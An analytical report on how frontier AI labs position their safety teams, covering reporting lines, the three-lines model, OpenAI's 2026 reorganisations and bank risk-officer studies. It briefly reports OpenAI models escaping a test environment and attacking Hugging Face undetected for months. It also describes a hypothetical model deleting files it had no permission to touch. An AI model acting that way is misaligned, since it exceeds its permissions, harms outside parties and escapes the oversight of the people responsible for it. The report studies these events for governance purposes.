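# Giving safety teams strategic standing inside frontier AI labs

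## What safety teams do in an AI lab and what strategic standing means

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. All three employ people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's models can do. Their teams have many different names, such as Safeguards, Safety Systems and Preparedness, and the names change often, so this report calls them all the safety function.

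Strategic standing is a safety team's power to change what a lab builds, when it trains models and whether it releases them. A team that only advises after managers have made those choices lacks this standing, even if its advice is good. Labs differ in how much of this power their safety teams have. Safety staff at one company help decide what to train, while those at another write a report on a model that the sales team has already promised to customers.

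A lab develops a model in stages over several months. Researchers first choose the data, the size of the model and the training method. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and code. In post-training, also known as fine-tuning, researchers shape its behaviour, partly with reward models, which score its answers so that training favours the better ones. Staff often use the model internally before the public does. The lab then runs final tests, releases the model and monitors how people use it.

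### Five kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend. They produce training methods, reward models and tests for behaviour such as deceiving the user. Most of this work is used in training, so it has to be ready early. A better reward model finished the week before a release is too late for that model and can only improve the next one.

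A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harms such as cyberattacks or weapons development, or carry them out itself. One common measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes uplift tests for cyber harm and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which the company runs with government bodies and private firms. Labs use the results to apply their safety frameworks, which are published rules linking measured risks to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

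OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but neither it nor the newspaper disputes that separate senior staff are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber.

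Evaluators once did most of their work just before release. Labs now want tests they can run throughout development, because developers can still fix a weakness found during training, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model can also do damage before any customer uses it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways this can happen: misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by the system itself. TNW reports that the third happened in 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. A check on the release decision does not cover damage like this, which came from the testing itself.

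Safeguards engineers build the protections around a model. At Anthropic, they run classifiers, which are versions of Claude that scan traffic in real time for particular kinds of rule-breaking. When a classifier flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, block the answer. This work is busiest between the first worrying test result and the launch. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that spammers could use the tool to produce and send more spam, so staff built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts.

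Trust and safety is the work of writing and enforcing usage rules, detecting misuse and protecting users of a released product. It produces the usage policy, account bans and investigation reports. TSPA's *Teams and Roles*, a guide for the profession, notes that it also produces referrals to the police. Most of the work happens after release. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators usually start by detecting suspicious activity. They then work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the person is, before banning the accounts and using the findings to strengthen the defences. Some trust and safety work can start much earlier. Anthropic's Safeguards staff discuss with the fine-tuning teams how Claude should behave. They also ask outside experts in terrorism, child safety and mental health where problems are likely, then test the models with difficult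 prompts on those subjects and judge the answers against the company's policies.

Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the lab's classifiers or account bans, so the other teams' work, however good, can't prevent misuse of a stolen model. Gomez and colleagues make the same point about tests of the model's behaviour. Security staff also control who can reach unreleased models, keep logs and respond to break-ins. They have to be at work from the first day of training, because the weights can be stolen from then on.

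### Five things to check

A senior title is poor evidence of strategic standing. Five facts are better evidence, and someone with access to a lab's calendars, budgets and rules can check all of them.

1. When safety staff come in. Find the date on which they first saw the plan for a model, and compare it with the date on which managers fixed the training run and the launch. Online platforms offer a rough comparison. For DSIT's *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a study for the British government's technology department, Deloitte interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders. In that small sample 65% said that their company involves them at the idea phase of a new product. Leaders whose companies typically called them in just before deployment said that this was too late.

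2. What they can stop. A decision right is a stated power to approve, delay or stop something, with a rule for who can overrule it. An invitation to the launch meeting is not a decision right. Nor is a habit of listening to the safety team, since a habit can lapse in the week when it matters.

3. What resources they control. A ring-fenced budget is money, staff or computing power that other teams cannot take without a named person's consent. Computing power deserves its own line in the budget, because evaluators need to run a large model many times over, often on the same chips that the product team wants.

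4. Who can punish or overrule them. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a team's goals, pay, staffing and budget; a dotted line is a second, weaker link to another manager. Escalation means taking an unresolved disagreement to a more senior person or body. The thing to find out is whether the person who hears the appeal, or who sets the safety chief's bonus, also answers for the launch date.

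5. What information they see. Safety staff may have the raw test logs, the incident reports and the training plans, or they may have a summary by the team under review. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, passes on a warning from research on risk oversight: reviewers may not realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them.

A hypothetical launch shows how a safety team can lack strategic standing in every respect. A lab appoints a chief safety officer, gives her a seat on the executive team and announces the appointment to the press. In January the head of research starts training a new model. The safety officer first hears of it in May, after the sales team has promised it to customers for June 1. Her testers borrow some computing power from the product team, which takes it back after four days. During a staff trial, the model deleted files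 it had no permission to touch, but the research team leaves this out of the two-page summary it sends her. At the launch meeting she asks for three more weeks, but no rule requires anyone to grant them. The chief product officer, who sets her bonus, refuses, and the model ships on time.

Nobody in that story broke a rule or deliberately hid anything. A veto alone would not have helped her, because she would have had to use it against her own boss, after four days of testing, without knowing about the worst result.

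### The three lines model

Many companies in other industries divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which is maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. People in the first line deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. People in the second line provide expertise on those risks, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the organisation's controls work and reports to its board rather than to the managers it checks. The IIA stresses that the lines are roles rather than departments, so one team, or even one person, can hold roles in both of the first two.

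Schuett described how this would work in an AI company. He put research leads and product managers in the first line, and risk management, legal and compliance staff in the second. Internal audit was the third, although labs the size of OpenAI or DeepMind usually had no such team when he wrote. He thought technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work, but that they rarely see risk management as their job and that companies arguably should not assign it to them.

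That advice is out of date because labs have since adopted safety frameworks in which a test result can determine which safeguards a release needs, so the evaluators, at least, now oversee risk. A more lasting difficulty is that most safety teams combine first-line building with second-line review.

| Kind of work | Building (first line) | Reviewing (second line) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Designs reward models and training methods | Tests trained models for misbehaviour |
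| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Designs containment measures, in some labs | Measures models against the safety framework |
| Safeguards engineering | Builds classifiers and account controls | Attacks those same classifiers to find gaps |
| Trust and safety | Bans accounts and handles reports | Writes the usage policy and checks that models follow it |
| Security | Runs access controls and logging | Tests other teams' defences |

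The two columns often concern the same system. Anthropic's Safeguards team helps shape Claude's training, builds the classifiers and then assesses how well the protections work. At OpenAI, one executive was responsible for both kinds of work. TNW reports that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems until July 2026, oversaw model alignment and rule-based reward systems, which are meant to make the model behave, as well as the preparedness evaluations, which test whether it is dangerous.

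The IIA allows such blending. It regards the second line as part of management and never fully independent of it, whatever the reporting line. Its strict rule is for auditors, who must decline to give assurance on work for which they are, or recently were, responsible. A lab can therefore staff its safety function with builders who also review, but it should not call their verdict independent.

A lab can choose integration or structural independence for its safety staff. Integration means placing them inside the research or product organisation whose work they assess. Structural independence means that the person who manages, pays and funds them is not responsible for the speed or sales of that work. Integration can involve them sooner. When Heidecke left, the OpenAI executive Mark Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in model and launch decisions,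 according to TNW. Under the five checks, that promise covers timing but not who can punish or overrule the safety staff who are involved early.

Critics of the three lines model, as summarised by Schuett, have found second-line teams failing in two ways. Some work too closely with profit-seeking staff and adopt their attitude to risk. Others lack the expertise to challenge what the first line does. In a frontier lab, fixing one problem tends to cause the other. The people best able to judge a new alignment method are usually those who built it or their close colleagues, so more distant reviewers are more independent but quite possibly less well informed.

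There is also little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, three-quarters said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The model is useful for working out, task by task, who owns a risk and who checks the owner, but filling in all three lines on paper does not show that a lab is safe.

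### Why trust and safety often sits apart from AI safety research

Trust and safety developed at online platforms. Drawing on their own careers at the Wikimedia Foundation and Google, Eissfeldt and Mukherjee (2023) recount in *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* that early teams formed when companies discovered awful uses of their products and needed someone to respond. The first recruits came from fields such as law enforcement, government, public health and crisis management. The work grew with the number of users, and by 2020 Meta, YouTube and Twitter had about 26,000 content reviewers between them. Companies generally classify this work as a cost centre, a department that spends money without earning any, and one leader interviewed by Deloitte for DSIT said the resulting push for efficiency ignores quality. Most of the leaders in that study worked in a department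 named trust and safety, either centralised or dispersed across products. Others worked under legal, compliance, finance, government affairs, information security or operations.

AI safety research started inside the labs. Its staff are mostly machine-learning researchers who study models that the public may never see and who need chips and access to training runs, so labs tend to put them near the other researchers. They also work on longer timescales than trust and safety teams. A trust and safety manager can count the reports handled and accounts closed this week, while an alignment researcher may spend a year on a method that fails. Few people have the background to lead both kinds of team.

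The two traditions met at OpenAI. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. Citing The Information, techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) reports that the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of new models. Safety work at the company later had separate leaders. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed a head of ethics, a head of safety systems and a former head of mission alignment among the departures.

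Anthropic has kept more of the platform tradition in one organisation. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safeguards* lists the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. A separate Safeguards Research Team studies how users get round a model's protections and how to monitor for misuse and misalignment. Anthropic says this team works closely with the wider Safeguards organisation, which builds and runs the defences.

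That kind of link matters because a single event can be relevant to both traditions. If a user gets a model to help break into a company's network, trust and safety staff need to ban the account, but the incident is also evidence that the evaluators' last test may have underestimated the model's abilities. When the two groups report to different executives, that evidence reaches the evaluators only if passing it on is part of someone's job.

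## Choosing whom the safety function reports to

A safety team's manager sets its pay and staffing, decides which meetings it attends, hears its complaints first and chooses whether to escalate them. Managers make these choices with their own goals in mind, since their own bosses set their bonuses. A lab that puts its safety staff under the head of product will therefore end up with a different safety function from one that puts the same people under its top lawyer, even if everyone means well.

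There is little evidence from AI labs, so arguments for or against having the safety team report to a particular manager rely mostly on reasoning about incentives. The closest thing to a practical guide is *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, in which the Trust and Safety Professional Association describes how online platforms organise this work. It draws on professional experience and has no data on which arrangement prevents more harm.

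### The possible managers

A safety chief who reports to the chief executive can take a disagreement with any other executive to the person who manages them both. TSPA treats this reporting line as the conventional sign that a company prioritizes the work. The arrangement also helps with staffing, because a chief executive can approve an unusual salary or an extra team without asking another manager. People who report to the chief executive also tend to be present when the other executives settle their plans.

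Executives one level down can miss those meetings, whatever their title. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, began reporting to the head of applications instead of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, and still did in April 2026. Citing The Information, Fortune adds that Altman left her out of important financial meetings, including one on a subject she had previously discussed with the group. This is one case, and the reporting line may not have caused the exclusion. Still, if a finance chief can be left out of financial meetings while her company prepares to sell shares to the public, a safety chief can also be left out of important meetings.

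The weakness of reporting to the chief executive is that chief executives are busy. They may barely read what the safety chief sends them, or have her report to someone else when fundraising takes up their time, as Altman did in March 2026. They are also responsible for the company's speed and sales, so even this reporting line doesn't make the safety function structurally independent.

The head of research is responsible for producing better models soon and recruits machine-learning specialists all year at market salaries. Alignment researchers and evaluators who report to this manager therefore get colleagues and pay that few other departments could offer. They can also see a training plan while it is still a draft. But if they want to delay the training run itself, they must oppose their own manager, who has promised it to the rest of the company. Hiring may also shift away from safety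 testing, because a research head with one vacancy has a reason to prefer someone who builds reward models over someone who will spend the year trying to show that finished models are unsafe.

The head of product is responsible for users, revenue and launch dates. Safeguards engineers and trust and safety staff can gain from reporting to this person, since they hear about new features early and can get them changed. They hear about training late, though, because the product team is also waiting for the model. Bonuses will probably favour work that customers notice, such as blocking fewer harmless requests. If safety staff want a launch delayed, they have to ask the person who set the date, which is why the safety officer failed in the hypothetical launch described earlier.

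The general counsel is responsible for lawsuits, fines and dealings with regulators. None of these duties depends on a quick launch, so the general counsel is closer to structural independence than the heads of research and product are. But TSPA warns that a team under the general counsel may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products. Lawyers often get involved only once there is something definite to review, and they may not take much interest in a danger that no law covers. A legal department's pay scale also makes it hard to recruit machine-learning researchers.

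A chief operating officer (COO) is used to running large teams and handling incidents, which suits account bans and user reports better than alignment research. TSPA sees reporting to the COO as a sign that safety is closely tied to business needs, with the risk that safety will be overruled when it conflicts with revenue.

A lab can also have the safety chief report to an executive day to day and, through a dotted line, to the board, so she can appeal if the chief executive turns her down. Non-executive directors aren't responsible for a particular model's speed or sales and, unlike the general counsel, don't work for a chief executive who is. But they meet only occasionally and can't get an evaluator into next week's planning meeting. The board link is weak if her everyday manager can still cut her pay or dismiss her without the board's agreement. She also needs to be able to speak to directors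 with no other executive present.

*OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-posted article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with the final say on model releases. It says the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter leads the committee and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining it in September 2026. Power over releases does not by itself make a safety chief report to the committee or give the committee any say over the chief's pay, staff or budget.

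The options also differ in how many levels of management a disagreement must pass through. Suppose the head of research owns the training schedule, the head of product owns the launch date, and both report to the chief executive. The safety chief wants a delay. The table shows how many managers she must go to before the dispute reaches someone in charge of both sides.

| Safety chief reports to | To delay a training run | To delay a launch |
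|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | One | One |
| Head of research | Two, starting with her opponent | Two, starting with a possible ally |
| Head of product | Two, starting with a possible ally | Two, starting with her opponent |
| Legal or operations | Two, starting with a bystander | Two, starting with a bystander |
| Chief executive, with a link to the board | One, then the board on appeal | One, then the board on appeal |

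When the safety team reports to the head of research, getting a delay can be easy or close to impossible, depending on what would be delayed. The head of research may be happy to help delay a launch, since that mostly burdens the product team. Asking them to delay a training run, and then going over their head if they refuse, takes much more courage. A lab that worries mainly about what happens during training, such as theft or a model breaking out of a test, should therefore be more wary of having safety report to research than a lab that worries mainly about misuse by customers.

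### One central team or staff in every unit

A lab must also decide whether its safety staff form one team, whoever the top manager is. In what TSPA calls the centralised model, a single team with one reporting line does all the trust and safety work. It advises product teams from the first idea onwards, but is responsible for the rules and their enforcement. In the dispersed model, there is no central team, and each business unit has its own trust and safety staff who report to the head of that unit.

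Centralising safety staff makes one person accountable, gives safety a representative among the executives, and makes the rules more consistent. But other managers may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new products. Dispersed staff are already in those discussions, but their managers are paid for growth, and TSPA warns that this gives the staff a reason to go along with decisions that neglect safety. Dispersed staff may also contradict each other. TSPA gives the example of a company in which every service has its own way of reporting abuse and separate reviewers who never talk to each other.

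Inconsistency could hide a danger in an AI lab. If one unit tests a model's biology skills and another tests its hacking skills, each may find a result just below its own limit, and nobody may be responsible for noticing that the same model produced both results.

TSPA reports that most large technology companies have centralised, though some use hybrids, especially those running several huge services. A central team can still have specialists. Some companies divide theirs by job, some by service and some by type of abuse, with one group for spam, say, and another for child safety. All the groups answer to one head, and where the division is by type of abuse, a single policy team writes guidance for everyone. From outside, this last arrangement can look a lot like dispersal, which is partly why OpenAI's dispute over Preparedness was so hard to follow.

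### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI has repeatedly set up separate teams for parts of its safety work and then closed them. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and moved the remaining members into its wider research. Less than ten days later, it announced a new board safety committee, Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do. The team lasted until October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Some of its work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) counted Brundage among several people at OpenAI who had run into problems over research they wanted to publish. A manager's goals can also affect what gets published,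 since an executive worried about the company's reputation has a reason to hold back a critical paper.

Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026, so it must have begun around when AGI Readiness ended. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, while Gizmodo says only that it seems to have been. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" when the team closed and resigned in July, a few days before news of Heidecke's departure.

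The Next Web reports no explanation from OpenAI for closing either team. It presents the closures as a pattern and quotes Jan Leike, Superalignment's co-leader, who complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The closures can also be read more charitably, because a company that changes its products every few months will reorganise often, and a team's work can continue if its members carry on with it elsewhere. One source told Axios that the wider executive departures in summer 2026 were a long-overdue removal of weak leaders.

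A separate name and a well-known leader gave neither team much protection. AGI Readiness ended when its leader resigned, whereas a finance department would normally continue under a new head. The closures don't establish whether OpenAI did less safety work afterwards.

### OpenAI's moves of March and July 2026

In March 2026 Altman told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, The Information reported. Secondhand accounts said that safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to another executive. In July Chen told the safety teams in a memo who their new manager would be, which is consistent with those accounts.

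If those accounts are right, the March move lowered the safety teams by a level and separated them from the security staff, leaving the two groups with no shared manager below Altman. When a model breaks out of a test environment, evaluators and security staff each have part of the problem to handle.

The second move became public on July 10, when Wired reported on Chen's memo. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen's memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), gave three reasons: OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", release cycles had become much shorter, and coordinating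 safety work was harder than ever. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

Together, the two moves added steps between the head of safety and Altman. While Altman oversaw safety directly, its head could take a dispute to him in one step. If safety then went to Chen, and Chen reports to Altman, the March move made it two. Since July, Jain has had to go through Glaese and Chen, which makes it three, and a specialist who reports to Jain needs four. In product disputes, the safety team faces Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, who took over the ChatGPT business in July. CNBC, as cited by PYMNTS, called him the new second-in-command.

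By having Glaese manage both research and safety staff, OpenAI gained a benefit that counting reporting steps leaves out. She can settle some disagreements between the two groups herself, so fewer have to go to more senior managers. The arrangement should work best for disputes about how to train a model and worst for disputes about when to sell it.

The company lost experienced people in the same weeks. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, Axios reports. She had also chaired OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. When an earlier head of Preparedness stepped down, OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had brought "all governance" of safety under that group. By mid-August, the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation, according to a Wired report cited by Axios.

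### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team and that senior staff from other existing teams had taken over its subjects. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Engadget refers to staff cuts, but TNW says nobody appears to have lost a job.

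An OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the company gave the same statement to another outlet. OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim" used in Chen's announcement a month earlier. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

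Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a team. OpenAI describes specialists in different dangers who answer to one head of safety, which is TSPA's centralised model divided by type of abuse. The newspaper describes people inside other teams who are each responsible for one danger, which is closer to dispersal. The same staff could fit either description, depending on who sets each specialist's goals and pay.

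Neither version has an obvious place for a head of Preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had one in early July, Dylan Scandinaro, whom it had hired from Anthropic in February. By August he had moved to work on AI that improves itself, according to TNW, and the company's statement named nobody between the subject leaders and Jain. So even if OpenAI is right that the team survives, the person who sees all of its results together now also runs the rest of safety systems. TNW's claim that no single team holds the whole picture may go too far, but there no longer seems to be a senior person whose only job is to see it.

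An outsider could settle most of this by checking who wrote each subject leader's last performance review, whether dangerous-capability evaluations have one budget or several, and who signed the combined assessment of the next model.

No later change has come to light. None of the post titles on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9, 2026 announces a new reporting line, though companies often move managers without a public post. In November OpenAI let in assessors from four outside organisations, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by Head Topics. This gives outsiders a limited view of the safety work but doesn't change whom its managers report to.

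### What the dates show about the Hugging Face attack

The dates rule out the simplest ways of blaming the reorganisations for the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to July 11–13. The Financial Times dates the end of Preparedness to late July, so the loss of that team can't have caused the attack. The merger under Glaese was public by July 10, so it can't have been a response to the attack, and it had been in place so briefly that it probably changed little about how staff set up the evaluation.

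By July, the March move may have left safety and security staff under separate executives for more than three months, and a gap between them could have let a badly isolated test go ahead. The dates make this possible but don't show that it happened. An investigator would need to find out who approved the test environment, whether anyone in safety or security objected, and which manager received the objection. TNW says that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. If so, it began before the merger and perhaps before the March move, so the dates are even weaker evidence that the separation contributed.

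The period after the attack is just as hard to interpret. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber skills had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. Evidently someone inside the new structure could still slow a model. But TNW points out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it can't be credited to either the remaining Preparedness staff or the merger.

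### The case for integration

Chen publicly justifies the merger by promising "an earlier and more direct role" for safety work. PYMNTS attributes these words to a statement he gave Wired, while The Next Web attributes them to his note to employees. The difference matters because a statement to the press does not instruct anyone inside the company.

The argument is strongest under the pressures he describes in his memo. If a lab releases models more and more often, a review that starts when the model is finished may have only a few days. A separate team has to hold up every release or approve models it has barely examined. Safety staff inside research can read the plan months earlier and ask for different training data while that change is still easy to make. They will also know things that written summaries rarely include, such as which tests the training has in effect prepared the model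 for, and they can fix the problems they find. TNW notes that a central team can turn into a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and many security organisations have moved their analysts in with the engineers for this reason.

People inside OpenAI can easily check Chen's promise. If it has been kept, safety staff should be seeing the plan for each model earlier than they did before July, and some training runs or launches should have changed because of what they said. His published remarks include no figures on either. OpenAI slowed one model in August and shelved another, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, so the merger has not stopped the company from holding a model back.

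The argument has a larger gap, because early involvement does not require the research organisation to control evaluators' pay. A written rule could give evaluators the training plan the day it is drafted, the raw test logs and a seat at the planning meeting, while somebody outside research sets their bonuses. Chen's reasons support this access much more strongly than they support a change of manager.

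A defender of the merger could reply that people gradually stop following such rules. Researchers talk most freely to their own colleagues, and people stop telling a team things once they see it as an obstacle, as TSPA found at online platforms. The case for the merger therefore depends on whether a lab can make its researchers share plans with people they don't work for.

### The case for independence

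Critics cited by The Next Web say that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Self-censorship may be a bigger problem than open disputes. An evaluator who knows that her manager has promised a model for June may choose a less demanding test, describe a bad result more gently, or put off raising it. Because no one overrules her, a board member or journalist who later looks for overruled objections won't find one, and may take the lack of disputes as a sign that everything was going well.

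Chen's memo can also support this side. He gives faster training and shorter release cycles as reasons for bringing safety closer to research, but safety staff may need to resist those same pressures, and his organisation trains the models. Safety staff's independence from the teams under pressure becomes more important as a company hurries more.

OpenAI's separate safety teams disappeared quickly, but they were independent in little more than name. Altman ran the company throughout and could close any of them. Their quick disappearance is evidence against creating a separate team without protecting its pay and budget, but it is only weak evidence about what a properly protected team would do. Banks and NASA have tried stronger forms of independence for much longer.

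David Robinson's recent resignation from OpenAI suggests that either side could overestimate how much reporting lines matter. Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, left after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He blamed the company's culture and its rush from launch to launch, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account is one person's view, but he saw the work closely, and he spent most of those years at the company before Altman gave up direct oversight of safety. If the rush already existed then, moving safety back under the chief executive would not be enough to end it.

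### Dividing the function

A lab can give different safety staff different reporting lines. Integration makes most sense for people who build things, such as alignment researchers and safeguards engineers, because their work is useless if it arrives late. They can report to the head of research. The evaluators who decide whether a model has crossed a limit in the safety framework have the strongest need for independence, so they can report to a safety chief under the chief executive, with a link to the board and a written right to see training plans as soon as the head of research does. Trust and safety staff can work within the product teams day to day while the safety chief sets their goals and pay.

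Under this arrangement, the evaluators will miss some of what researchers tell each other informally, and the lab will need people who can do the same technical work in two departments. Lending researchers to the evaluation team for a year would help with both problems, provided that nobody judges a model they recently helped to train. A lab with six evaluators may find a separate department absurd, but it can still have someone other than the person who has promised the next model decide their pay and promotions.

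## What banks and NASA show about reporting lines

The case for keeping evaluators outside the research organisation has so far relied on reasoning about incentives. Banks provide data, because many have employed chief risk officers since the 1990s and they publish enough about their executives, losses and share prices for economists to compare them. A chief risk officer oversees all the risks a bank takes, and often has to restrain colleagues whose bonuses grow with those risks. A safety chief whose colleagues have promised a launch has a similar job.

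### Risk officers who reported to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether a risk officer's reporting line predicted how well a bank came through the crisis of 2007–2008. It compared how American banks organised risk management in 2006 with how their share prices moved from July 2007 to December 2008. The full sample had 372 banks, but the paper established reporting lines for only 85, mostly large ones. The risk officer reported to the board in seven of these and to the chief executive in six. The other 72 had neither arrangement, and many had no chief risk officer among their top executives.

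Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average. After adjusting for differences such as size, capital and type of business, Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a reporting line to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than the 72 banks with neither arrangement, while those with a line to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Profits followed the same pattern.

Rank, in the form of a seat on the bank's executive board, had no significant link with returns. All six risk officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat. Banks with a risk committee on the board did worse unless the committee met often. On the study's main estimate, it had to meet more than six times a year to cancel out the disadvantage, and the average committee met about four times.

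The results for reporting lines look strong, but they come from just 13 banks. If one of the seven banks with a line to the board had done 70 points better than expected, that alone would have raised the group's average by ten points. Aebi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a longer crisis period, other measures of profit and an adjustment for how each bank had fared in an earlier crisis in 1998. The pattern held each time, but every check used the same few banks.

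It is also odd that the six banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did far worse than banks with no risk officer. If that reporting line merely left a risk officer too weak to matter, the two groups should have done about equally well. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive bent on growth neglects risk, but that could equally happen at a bank without a risk officer. Perhaps the six banks put a senior person in charge of risk because they had taken on unusual risks.

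Because the study uses reporting lines from 2006, the crisis can't have caused them. But cautious directors might both have the risk officer report to them and avoid bad mortgages, in which case their caution, not the reporting line, would explain the smaller losses. Economists often deal with this problem by finding an instrument, which is something that changes the reporting line but affects the bank's results in no other way. Aebi and colleagues write that no valid instrument exists here. Their study therefore shows that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had smaller losses, but not that the reporting line was the cause.

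### Separating powerful risk officers from cautious banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried harder to separate the effect of a risk officer's power from the effect of a bank's caution. They scored the risk management of 72 large American banking groups for each year from 1994 to 2009. These groups held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli's index combines six facts. Four are about the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether that person is among the five best-paid executives, and how the pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are about the board committee that oversees risk: whether any independent member has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. They weighted the facts using principal component analysis, a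 statistical method that sets the weights according to how the six vary together.

The index leaves out the reporting line, so the study is about rank, pay and the board's attention. The pay figures are also partly guesswork, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and most risk officers weren't among them. Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that these officers earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive.

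Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the whole period. Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index, a common yardstick for a sizeable difference, went with about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They warn against relying on the exact size of the crisis results, because those comparisons can't account for every difference between banks.

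They then compared each bank with itself in other years, using data from 1995 to 2010. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a bank, including a cautious culture. In this comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index went with 13% less tail risk. For an average bank, that would reduce the typical fall on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. This is a useful improvement, but it would be unlikely to save a failing bank.

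A bank's caution can also change. A new chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, and comparing the bank before and after would then make the effect of the sale look like an effect of the promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this with an instrumental variable. Banks in general strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian financial crisis and a change in American banking law. Ellul and Yerramilli used the average increase among other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. Because the prediction is based on what similar banks did, changes in the bank's own caution should have little effect on it. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk.

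This makes a purely accidental link less likely, but banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and the same regulators, which could affect their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in caution can't explain the whole result. They think caution and control both matter and are very difficult to tell apart.

They also found signs that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. Bad losses alone apparently didn't persuade them to give their risk officers more power.

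Ellul and Yerramilli also looked separately at the risk officer's pay and the board's oversight. Banks with better-paid risk officers had higher profits in the crisis. Fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were linked mainly to better board oversight. Neither pay nor oversight was significantly linked to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. A company that copied only one part of the index, such as by giving its risk officer a large raise, would therefore have little reason to expect the benefit of the whole index.

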